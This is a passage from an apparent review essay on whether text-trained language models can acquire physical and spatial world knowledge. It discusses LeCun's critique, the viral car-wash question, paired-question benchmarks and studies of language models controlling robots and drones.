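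In another version, the researchers multiplied the stated measurement by a factor between 0.001 and 700. The correct answer changes by the same factor, so a model that used the method above would score as well as before. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 15.4%. Models tended to give realistic values even when these contradicted the question. This may be partly reasonable, since a person who read that a car was 2.8 kilometres long might suspect a misprint. But this tendency also means that an accurate answer to an ordinary question may come from general knowledge rather than from the video.

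The researchers also split the calculation into separate questions about the known measurement in pixels, the scale, the unknown quantity in pixels and its real value. GPT-5 improved to 53.7%, but most models got worse, and ChatGPT-5.1 fell to 27.7%. As in the perspective-taking example, a wrong measurement at the start made the later answers wrong too.

### Separating knowledge, perception and tracking

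A wrong answer to a spatial question can mean that the model lacks a fact, misperceives the scene or loses track of an intermediate result. To find out which, researchers can give the model the same problem as a picture, as a written list of the objects' positions, and as that list plus the correct intermediate result.

If a model does much better with a written list of positions than with a picture, poor perception caused many of its errors. If also giving it the intermediate result improves its performance much further, it was making mistakes in the earlier steps. If it still fails with only one simple step left, it probably lacks the rule for that step. The list should give only positions, because stating which maze cells connect, for example, solves part of the problem for the model.

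Existing studies cover parts of this comparison. On perspective taking, GPT-4o scored 27% with pictures and 56% with typed grids that it could read almost perfectly, which points to both poor perception and poor tracking. *SPHERE* (2024) gave vision models the correct intermediate answers to questions about photographs. On questions about moving objects, this raised Llama-3.2-Vision 90B's score from 55.3% to 74.0%, which means many of its errors came from getting the intermediate answers wrong. The smaller 11B version improved by only 1.4 points, which suggests that it also had trouble using those answers to reach the final one.

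Missing knowledge seems to matter most when models must match spatial words to pictures. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog on a table and under it. All 18 vision models they tested did poorly. The researchers attributed this partly to the shortage of spatial descriptions in web captions. Those models had seen plenty of pictures, so more pictures with the same kind of caption would not have solved the problem.

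Missing facts are a less likely explanation for failures on written scenes. Everything needed for the perspective-taking problem is in the grid or in a school geometry book. The written mazes also show every wall, and o1 and o3-mini answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a shortage of facts is unlikely to explain why the other models, including three that also reason at length, did so much worse. LeCun could reply that keeping track of a changing scene is what a world model does, and that a system that cannot do it lacks something more important than facts. This is a fair criticism of the models that fail. But Othello-GPT learned to keep track of a board from lists of moves alone, so one language model's failure on a typed maze doesn't show that text cannot teach this ability.

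## The examples critics chose and how later models answered them

Critics of language models often argue from a single everyday situation that any adult understands and a model gets wrong. People remember such examples and try them again whenever a new model comes out. Researchers have tested dozens of models on a question about a car wash, but the evidence for each older example is only one or two published answers.

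### Two tables, seven gears and nine eggs

LeCun's example of the pushed table was a prediction, not based on any model's answer. Later models answer it correctly, which counts against the prediction if they learned only from text and had not read the interview. GPT-3.5 comes closest to meeting both conditions. It did not process images, and OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cut-off for its main training text, four months before the interview. But the people who wrote and rated answers for its later training could have supplied the fact. A correct answer is also more convincing if the model still answers correctly when the situation changes. For example, it should say that pushing the table moves a cup on it but not a lamp hanging just above it.

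The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published tests of GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. In one, the reader wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 continued the story by cutting the door in half with a table saw. Most people would tip the table on its side, so that its height has to fit the doorway's width. A table 75 cm high and 100 cm wide would then fit through a doorway 80 cm wide and 200 cm high. GPT-3 had been trained to continue text rather than give advice, so its answer may have been a prediction of how a silly story would go on. We can't tell from one such continuation whether the model lacked the fact that tipping the table can work.

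In 2023 LeCun posed a puzzle about seven gears in a ring, each meshing with the gears on both sides. If gear 3 turns clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? Meshing gears turn in opposite directions. Gear 7 is four steps from gear 3 in one direction around the ring, so it should turn clockwise. In the other direction, through gears 2 and 1, it is three steps away, so it should turn anticlockwise. It can't do both, so the ring is locked. A closed ring of *n* gears can turn only if

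(−1)ⁿ = 1

which means that *n* must be even. Any introduction to gears explains how two of them turn, so a wrong answer would point to incomplete reasoning more than to a fact missing from text.

Defenders choose examples too. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4, which did not process images, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested putting the book at the bottom, the eggs on it in three rows of three, then the laptop, the bottle and the nail. If the laptop, bottle and nail weigh 2.5 kg together, each egg carries about 280 grams, which an eggshell can easily bear. But eggs roll, so the stack might slide apart, and a reader could find the answer impressive without noticing this.

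More than three years after he began collecting GPT-2's mistakes, Marcus granted in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that "lots of individual mistakes have been addressed". He still thought language models lacked robust world models of how events unfold, and considered this their central flaw. He also recalled that LeCun had played down his examples in 2019 as about mathematics, but had later adopted much the same criticism.

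It is unclear how reliably later models handle the gears, the dining table or the eggs. People who post answers online usually show one attempt, which they may have picked from several. The systems that scored over 90% on Global PIQA would probably do well, but this is an inference from their scores on other questions.

### A car wash 50 metres away

The car-wash question is much better documented. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a social media post of 15 February 2026. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking.

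The solution takes only a very small world model. Write the situation as a pair, with the person's location first and the car's second:

- Start: (home, home)
- After walking: (car wash, home)
- After driving: (car wash, car wash)

The goal depends on the second location, so only driving achieves it, whatever the distance.

A few days later, Opper, a company that sells access to models, published a larger test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that Opper asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Two were right eight times, GPT-5 was right seven times, 12 were right between one and six times, and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar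 was right on the first run but wrong on all ten later runs.

Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* each time, it gets ten out of ten with probability *p*¹⁰. This is at least 5% for any *p* above

0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

so a perfect record is compatible with a model that is wrong about a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, a model with no correct answers could still be right about a quarter of the time.

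The polling company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better than this and 46 did worse (Wunderlich gives 48, which does not match the scores). The comparison is rough, because each person answered once, while each model answered the same question repeatedly. Very few adults can be unaware that a car has to be at the car wash. If everyone who thought about the question chose "drive" and everyone else picked at random, the share *g* who picked at random would satisfy

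1 − *g*/2 = 0.715, so *g* = 0.57

The human score probably measures attention more than knowledge of cars.

In May 2026 Christopher Horrocks reported 51 new single runs in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. He used the chat interfaces that ordinary customers use, and the question put the car wash 100 feet away. He classed 21 runs as failures. Four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, failed with reasoning off and gave identical text, so these were hardly four independent results. With reasoning on, all except GPT-5.4 passed. Newer models did not always do better. Mistral's new default model answered correctly in none of its three modes, whereas its predecessor had succeeded in two.

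| Example | Date | First answer | Later answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table through a doorway | August 2020 | GPT-3 cut the door in half | Not established | Marcus and Davis |
| Object on a pushed table | January 2022 | None; LeCun predicted failure | Correct, but the explanation is now public | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Seven gears in a ring | 2023 | Not established | Not established | LeCun |
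| Stack with nine eggs | 2023 | GPT-4 gave a plausible order | Not established | Bubeck and colleagues |
| Trip to a car wash | February 2026 | Four assistants recommended walking | 5 of 53 models right in all ten runs (February); 21 of 51 runs failed (May) | Li and colleagues; Wunderlich; Horrocks |

### Missing knowledge or a misread question

Some wrong answers contain the fact the model supposedly lacks. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Right answers can also mislead. Sonar chose "drive", but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

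In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions, 20 times each. With only the question, the model never recommended driving. Adding details about the car, including where it was parked, raised its score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. If the model had lacked a fact about cars, the extra details should have helped more than these instructions.

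This remedy was much less reliable in long prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same kind of instructions. When the instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one prompt and 6 out of 20 with another. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Five other answers mentioned it but did not recommend driving.

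Wu and colleagues found that models could often supply the relevant fact once the original framing was gone, but they tested this on a favourable selection of cases. They re-asked only the questions where four models had noticed the hidden obstacle but carried on regardless, and all four then gave sound answers in over 90% of these cases. Such cases made up 16.1% of DeepSeek R1's answers. The researchers put another 59.7% in a more serious category of failure and did not re-ask those questions, so some of those answers may reflect missing knowledge.

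The car-wash failures seem to come more from not applying knowledge than from lacking it. People make the same mistake, reasoning modes often correct it, and models can usually state the relevant fact when asked. The user still gets a wrong answer, though, and the failures fit LeCun's separate complaint that language models do not plan.

### What text-only models answered

Li and colleagues tested seven models whose weights anyone can download. Six of them, four Qwen3 models from Alibaba and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, process only text, and their developers released them in 2025, before anyone posted the question. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other, without letting it reason first:

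*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score favours walking over driving. With the car wash 100 metres away, five of the six text-only models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, averaged 13.8, or odds of about a million to one for walking. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six, averaging −2.4, or odds of 11 to one for driving.

GPT-OSS-120B is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no text-only model could get this question right without having seen it. But the researchers also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. A model that fully understood that the car had to come along should have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, with about the same score. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for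 both trips, and making the destination a car wash only lowered it by a roughly constant amount.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Average effect of the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

The need to bring the car seems to have affected Qwen3-32B slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. Some of the effect may come from the word "car" itself, which makes "drive" a more likely next word whether or not a model understands the goal.

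GPT-OSS-120B did much worse when it wrote out its answers. It chose "drive" in one of Opper's ten runs. Li and colleagues found that it answered 31.7% correctly on a broader set of questions in which some object has to be at the destination. The same model can therefore score well or badly depending on how it is asked.

### Changing one fact

A model can also get the car-wash question right by always recommending the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of questions in which a small change reverses the best answer. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, can walk. Another pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Some of the 100 pairs in their main test concern rules or services, such as a copy shop that cannot certify a document, so the test does not measure only physical knowledge.

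Let *p*₁ be how often a model chooses the more demanding action, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and *p*₀ how often it chooses that action when the requirement does not apply. The researchers score a model by the difference:

*S* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

A model that always recommends driving scores zero, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Model | Input | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
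| DeepSeek R1 | text | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | text and images | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | text | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | text | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | text and images | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | text and images | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek R1's result is the best evidence here for what a text-only model can do. R1 came close to the human raters and did at least as well as several models trained on images. DeepSeek published R1's weights in 2025, so if the company that ran the model for the test used those weights, its training data did not include the viral question either. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which their raters mostly agreed.

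Questions in which an object has to be at the destination remained difficult. Across the ten models in this test, *p*₁ was 0.73 for such questions and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other types. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. In the researchers' broader set, where models wrote their answers freely, DeepSeek R1 answered 57.8% of questions of this type correctly. The weakness looks specific to keeping track of where things are, since the same models usually identified when a tool could not do a job.

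Paired questions also cast doubt on apparent remedies. Wu and colleagues improved scores by telling models to check first whether a task was possible. But every task in their test had an obstacle, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved *S*, by 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for success hardly changed its answers when the requirement applied, but made it choose the more demanding action more often when the requirement did not. Jo's instructions worked very well on the original question, but they would also need to be tested with the gift card.

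### How publication changes an example

Once an example is famous, a newer model may answer it correctly because it reasons better, because its training data included an article that gives the solution, or because developers trained it on similar questions. Horrocks noted that Anthropic's models did well on this question and that people had tested them on it more than any others, but he could not tell whether the two were connected.

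A question's fame can also make a model do worse. In April 2026, DeepSeek R1 in the company's chat interface reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May it still described the question as a humorous or paradoxical riddle but kept the right answer. DeepSeek had updated the model in the meantime, so the May result does not show what the original R1 could do.

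A model that memorises "drive" as the answer to any question about a car wash will pass every repetition of the original question but fail when the errand is to buy a gift card there. Paired questions reduce the benefit of memorisation but don't eliminate it, because a model that has read a discussion of the trick may learn to look for hidden requirements in general. That would be a real improvement, though it would come from text that people wrote in response to machines' mistakes.

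### What one answer can prove

One text-only model is enough to refute the claim that no such model will ever answer a particular question, provided it had not seen the question and answers correctly for the right reason. The reason matters because a model that guesses between "walk" and "drive" will be right half the time.

LeCun's general claim about training on text is much harder to refute with correct answers to individual examples, because he can accept that a model has mastered tables and car washes and offer a new example. This is legitimate as long as he doesn't treat each new failure as proof of a permanent limit. If the next text-only model answers each new example correctly, the claim loses support, even though no single answer refutes it.

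The way people find examples also exaggerates failure. Suppose a model answers 99% of everyday questions correctly and a critic tries 100 of them. The chance of finding at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A critic can truthfully publish a model's mistake without telling readers about the other questions it was asked. A defender who publishes only a clever answer about stacking eggs creates the opposite impression. Selection also affects research. Wu and colleagues kept questions that had fooled a strong model during development, so their failure rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

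### A fair retest

A better test of any of these examples would go roughly as follows:

1. Critics and defenders agree in advance which result would count against each side.
2. They write many new questions that depend on the same physical fact, in pairs whose answers differ. Eight gears replace seven, for instance, and the ring can turn.
3. People who have not seen the intended answers respond to all of the questions, and the organisers drop any that are ambiguous.
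4. The organisers keep the questions private and record a digital fingerprint of the file, which later proves that nobody changed it.
5. They test text-only models with published training data, and search those data for the questions and for statements of the fact.
6. They run every question several times in a new conversation, and record the exact model and whether its reasoning mode was on.
7. They publish all of the answers, including the ones that spoil a good story.

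Li and colleagues had five raters judge each version of each question before giving it to any model, recorded fingerprints of the files, and ran every question seven times on each model. They would have learned more by adding questions than by repeating the same ones more times. If a model answers one question correctly 100 times in a row, we can be fairly sure it fails on that question less than 3% of the time, but we learn little about how it would do on other questions.

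The human comparison group should answer under the same conditions as the models. Ideally, one group would answer quickly and another would have time and a reason to concentrate. The difference between them would show how much human error comes from haste, much as comparing a model's results with its reasoning mode on and off does for the model.

Scoring also needs care. Li and colleagues used a model to grade answers and told it about the hidden requirement. In cases where the requirement no longer applied, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. A grader that received only the question, the correct answer and the response made no mistakes on the same material.

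After every wrong answer, even one in which the model never mentioned the problem, the organisers should ask separately about the fact itself, such as where a car has to be for someone to wash it. If a text-only model gets the separate question wrong in many wordings, and larger models trained on more text do no better, LeCun would have the kind of example he was looking for when he described the pushed table.

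## Language models controlling robots

When a language model controls a robot, its answer is an action, and the physical result shows whether it was right. If the model closes the gripper two centimetres to the left of a cup, the cup stays on the table, however sensible the model's explanation was. The model has no answer options whose wording could reveal the right choice, and having read about a famous puzzle does not help it find this particular cup. Robot tasks also avoid part of Trott's objection to written tests, because nobody has to put the correct answer into words to score the model.

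### Choosing sensible steps

An early system called SayCan, which *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced, showed that a language model can choose sensible steps for a robot. The researchers gave the robot a set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the can", and trained the skills from demonstrations or by trial and error. At each step, SayCan scores every skill by multiplying two probabilities:

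score = *p*(description | instruction) × *p*(success | situation)

The robot chooses its next skill by multiplying two scores for each option. The language model scores how well the skill suits the request, and a network trained on the robot's own experience estimates the skill's chance of success. Suppose someone asks for help with a spilled drink, and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3. If the sponge is out of reach, picking it up might have a 10% chance of success and going to the counter a 90% chance. The combined scores are then 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first.

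SayCan's language models learned from text alone, and that was enough to teach them which household steps suit a request. But they did not have to locate objects, such as a sponge, or determine how to grip them.

### Results by level of control

In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 general-purpose models, half of them Anthropic's, performed when they had to do more of this work themselves. The simplest simulated tasks were keeping a pendulum upright, controlling a hopping leg, and playing a pinball-like game that the researchers invented because the other two tasks appear often in training data. The study also used a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 joints (the Unitree G1), a robotic arm in simulated kitchens, and a real Go2.

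A model could control these bodies in four ways, though not every body allowed all of them:

- Direct control: the model chooses the motor forces at each step or, for the arm, each small movement of the hand.
- Programming: the model writes a Python program that reads the sensors and controls the motors.
- Training: the model sets up reinforcement learning, which produces a controller by trial and error.
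- Supervision: the model gives high-level instructions to a controller that somebody else has already trained.

| What the model decides | Simulated robot | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Motor forces at each step | Quadruped | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but could not make it stand up |
| A program that sets the motor forces | Quadruped | Three Claude models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
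| Motor forces, a program or a training set-up | Humanoid | No model ever made it stand up |
| Small movements of the hand | Arm | 5.5% of attempts at kitchen tasks succeeded |
| Walking speed and direction | Quadruped | 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |

Performance fell sharply when the models lost the trained controller. On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, Claude Mythos Preview had the highest success rate under direct control, 5.5%, or 11 of 200 attempts, and many models never succeeded. But each task has about six stages, from finding the object to putting it down. A model that gets each stage right 62% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete

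0.62⁶ ≈ 5.7%

of its attempts. The best model may therefore have been fairly good at single stages, and Berman and colleagues did find that newer models reached and grasped objects more often than older ones.

Every model did much better on the same tasks when it supervised MolmoAct, a network that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the model could accept, change or replace it. Yet MolmoAct scored higher alone than under any model's supervision. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, however, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts.

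GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote strong programs for balancing the quadruped but did badly when they chose the motor forces themselves. A program can apply a written rule, such as Polanyi's rule for cyclists, fast enough for the rule to be useful.

The combined score across all the robot bodies, excluding navigation tasks, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Gains were most consistent with high-level control. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the form of control as on the model. They expect later models to do better, and recommend that safety tests give models access to trained controllers, because testing a model alone would understate what it can do.

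### Where the failures came from

Delay would have caused most attempts to have a language model balance a legged robot directly to fail. Keeping the robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model chose each command. They did not pause it for the robot arm, which does not fall over between commands.

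Poor perception explains a large part of the arm's failures. In one test, the models could move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. The hand movements were as hard as before, so many of the earlier failures must have come from misjudging where things were. On the navigation tasks, a compass reading in degrees helped every model, while depth overlays did not.

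Better perception would not solve every problem. In one task, the model received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write all the walking commands in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

Models had similar problems controlling the real Go2. They often stopped too far from a table they had to reach, and none completed a loop around the office corridors. They missed turnings or continued as if they had turned when they had not. Grok 4.1 Fast walked the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door. In another run, Opus 4.6 noted that a bin was to the left of the centre mark on its camera image, concluded that the way was clear, and walked the robot into the bin. These informal trials were too few to give reliable success rates.

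### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) studied how much a model helps people control a robot. The company randomly divided employees who were not robotics experts into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first used the manufacturer's hand-held controller, then wrote their own program to steer the robot, and finally tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

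The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was greatest in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed a false claim it found online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself. The experiment gives only a rough idea of the benefit because it had only two teams, lasted one day and involved participants who used Claude daily.

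In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone. Over three trials, it took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. An older model, Opus 4.1, could not do the work alone in 2025.

Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball back. Its program moved the robot behind the ball but pushed the ball with too little control. People with some practice could bring the ball back using the hand-held controller, by watching the ball and correcting its course after every push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so code can express what the task requires. Much of what Opus 4.7 did well, such as connecting to sensors, depends on knowledge that people write down in manuals and code.

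### Household errands

In October 2025, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot. The robot's software already handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, so the models had to solve very little of the problem of movement themselves. A model could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map, send the robot to a point on it and exchange messages with people. Each model tried each of six errands five times. Three people who did not know the building or the errands beforehand controlled the same robot through a web page with the same tools.

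| Errand | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the exit and find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
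| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The models planned long routes by picking points in a straight line towards the goal, even when walls were in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on that errand to luck, because repeated failed attempts let the robot drift around a corner. Some of the other mistakes had little to do with space. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then returned to its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. Any of these models could probably have explained that a person must take the butter before the robot leaves, so this looks like the car-wash mistake, in which models had the relevant fact but did not apply it.

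Gemini ER 1.5, a Google model with extra training for robots, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27%), compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training did not help, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Newer models have improved on related tasks. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models wrote software for a drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched a human-AI team's reference programs on four of five parts in at least one of ten runs. It failed to build an accurate three-dimensional model of the office from video, and the real drone flew toward a wall that its software had misidentified as a doorway.

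### Knowing what to do and producing the movement

Many of these results suggest that language models can choose what a robot should do but cannot produce the movements. This would fit the content of written text, which includes plenty of instructions for household jobs but few records of the bodily skills that people cannot describe. In SayCan, language models chose the steps and trained skills carried out the movements. Mythos Preview rarely finished a kitchen task when it had to move the hand itself. Opus 4.7 programmed the robot dog in minutes but could not guide the ball.

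Butter-Bench does not fit, because the models failed at errands even though the robot's software controlled its movement. The long corridor course does not fit either, because a trained controller did the walking.

Results for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are even harder to reconcile with this division. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) had it control a robotic arm by writing numbers that specify where the hand should go. On 20 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 90% of runs. On the full set of 120 tasks, their system scored 83.3%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system. It also succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on real tasks it had not been trained on. These tasks differ from those in *Claude plays robotics*, so the scores are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 5.5%, but they show that a general-purpose model controlling an arm can now succeed most of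 the time on some tasks.

Wu and colleagues also investigated what the model was good at. When they asked for joint angles instead of hand positions, it usually wrote code to calculate them. This calculation requires only geometry. For an arm with two segments of lengths *a* and *b* that must reach a point at coordinates (*x*, *y*) from its shoulder, the angle θ through which the elbow bends satisfies

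cos θ = (*x*² + *y*² − *a*² − *b*²) / (2*ab*)

If both segments of a robot arm are 30 cm long and the cup is 30 cm forward and 30 cm up from the shoulder, the elbow must bend by 90 degrees. Textbooks contain the formula for this angle, and a model that has learned it can calculate the angle once it has the cup's position. If its estimate of that position is off by 3 cm, the angle will be wrong even though the calculation is correct.

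Estimating an object's position seems to be the harder part. In these tests, raising the image resolution from 224 × 126 to 640 × 360 pixels increased the success rate from 65% to 83.3%. At the lower resolution, removing the camera on the robot's wrist cut the success rate from 65% to 30%. When the model only had to estimate an object's position, its errors were about as large as the distance by which the gripper missed in failed grasps. The cursor in Berman and colleagues' kitchens had also helped by making positions easier to estimate.

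*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra's individual actions on 12 sets of robot tasks. Problems with grasping were the most common cause of failure, and only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. But this figure is weak evidence about the quality of the model's plans, because the researchers compared each action with the intention the model had just stated. If the model said it would pick up the wrong cup and then did so, the action would not count as a wrong choice. GPT-6 Astra also did most of the grading itself, although its judgements agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400 actions.

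Their evidence about recovery is more informative. About half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action, and the model eventually corrected 57.7% of all the failures they analysed. A model that can look again after missing a cup does not need to get the movement right the first time. *CaP-X* (2026) reports a similar effect for models that write robot programs. These models did worse when they had only basic commands, but several rounds of feedback could bring them level with models that had more convenient commands.

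The failures are therefore better explained by models often losing track of where things are, which causes errors in both plans and movements. This explanation does not cover everything. Balancing a humanoid requires constant small corrections, and none of the results for GPT-6 Astra involve keeping a legged robot upright. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) also notes that direct control by such models remains limited in speed and precision.

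### What the results can show about text

The newer models had also learned from images, so their successes do not show that text was enough. Their failures may come from how they process images rather than from inadequacies in text. Berman and colleagues tested whether image processing was the problem by replacing the camera images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently got something from the images that the descriptions left out, which supports LeCun's view that language discards physical detail. But Gemini may have omitted details that words could convey, and a list of exact coordinates might have helped much more.

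The supplied software also makes the results hard to interpret. If a controller handles walking or converts hand positions into joint angles, the model doesn't need to know how to do so. Time limits can hide a model's ability. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) mentions a test on real robot arms that limited GPT-6 Astra to 20 calls and a quarter of full speed, so a failure might mean that the model ran out of calls. A stricter test of LeCun's claim would give a text-only model the exact positions of all the objects after every movement, and no time limit.

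### How much robot data companies use

Companies train robot controllers on more than text. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts with a network already trained on a broad range of data. Depending on the company, this data includes images and text, video, simulations or recordings of physical work. To get the best results on the harder tasks, the companies then train the network further on the specific task.

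The amount of training data varies enormously. Generalist AI reports in *GEN-1* that it trained the model from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data, nearly twice the 270,000 hours it reported for its predecessor, *GEN-0*. Half a million hours is about 31 times the 16,000 waking hours that LeCun counts for a four-year-old. Further training can use much less data. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of a set of difficult household tasks, on which its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's newer model can also do some tasks absent from its training data.

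These figures show what companies use, which may be more than a robot needs. GPT-6 Astra beat several specialised controllers without any training on the tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what physical data it was trained on. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that developers build several robot models on top of language models, whereas people learn to act in the world before they learn to speak. Researchers could find out how many hours of recordings text can replace by training two robot models on the same recordings, with only one starting from a network already trained on text.

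## Whether general intelligence needs the knowledge that text leaves out

A system that wrote excellent proofs but could not pick up a cup would be generally intelligent by some definitions and not by others. LeCun's conclusion about text depends on the claim that general intelligence requires knowledge that text leaves out, so the choice of definition can determine whether his conclusion holds before anyone runs a test.

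### Definitions with and without a body

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from this tradition, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They keep ten areas, including sight and hearing, each worth 10 points out of 100. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could therefore score 95% on a test of this kind and still be unable to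 control a body.

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, but ignorance of everyday physical facts explains little of the shortfall. The commonsense questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, are worth two points, and GPT-4 got both. GPT-5 lost the most points on storing new long-term memories, where it scored zero out of ten. A strictly text-only system could never reach 100, because it would lose the 20 points for sight and hearing and a few more for remembering pictures and sounds. But a person blind from birth would also lose most of the visual points, and hardly anyone would say that person lacks general intelligence.

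In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) assess general intelligence by ten faculties, including perception and "generation", which covers speech, text, computer control and movement. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. By this standard, a system that cannot move falls short of general intelligence. However, they measure what a system can do, not how it learned to do it, so their definition leaves open whether a system could learn to move from text.

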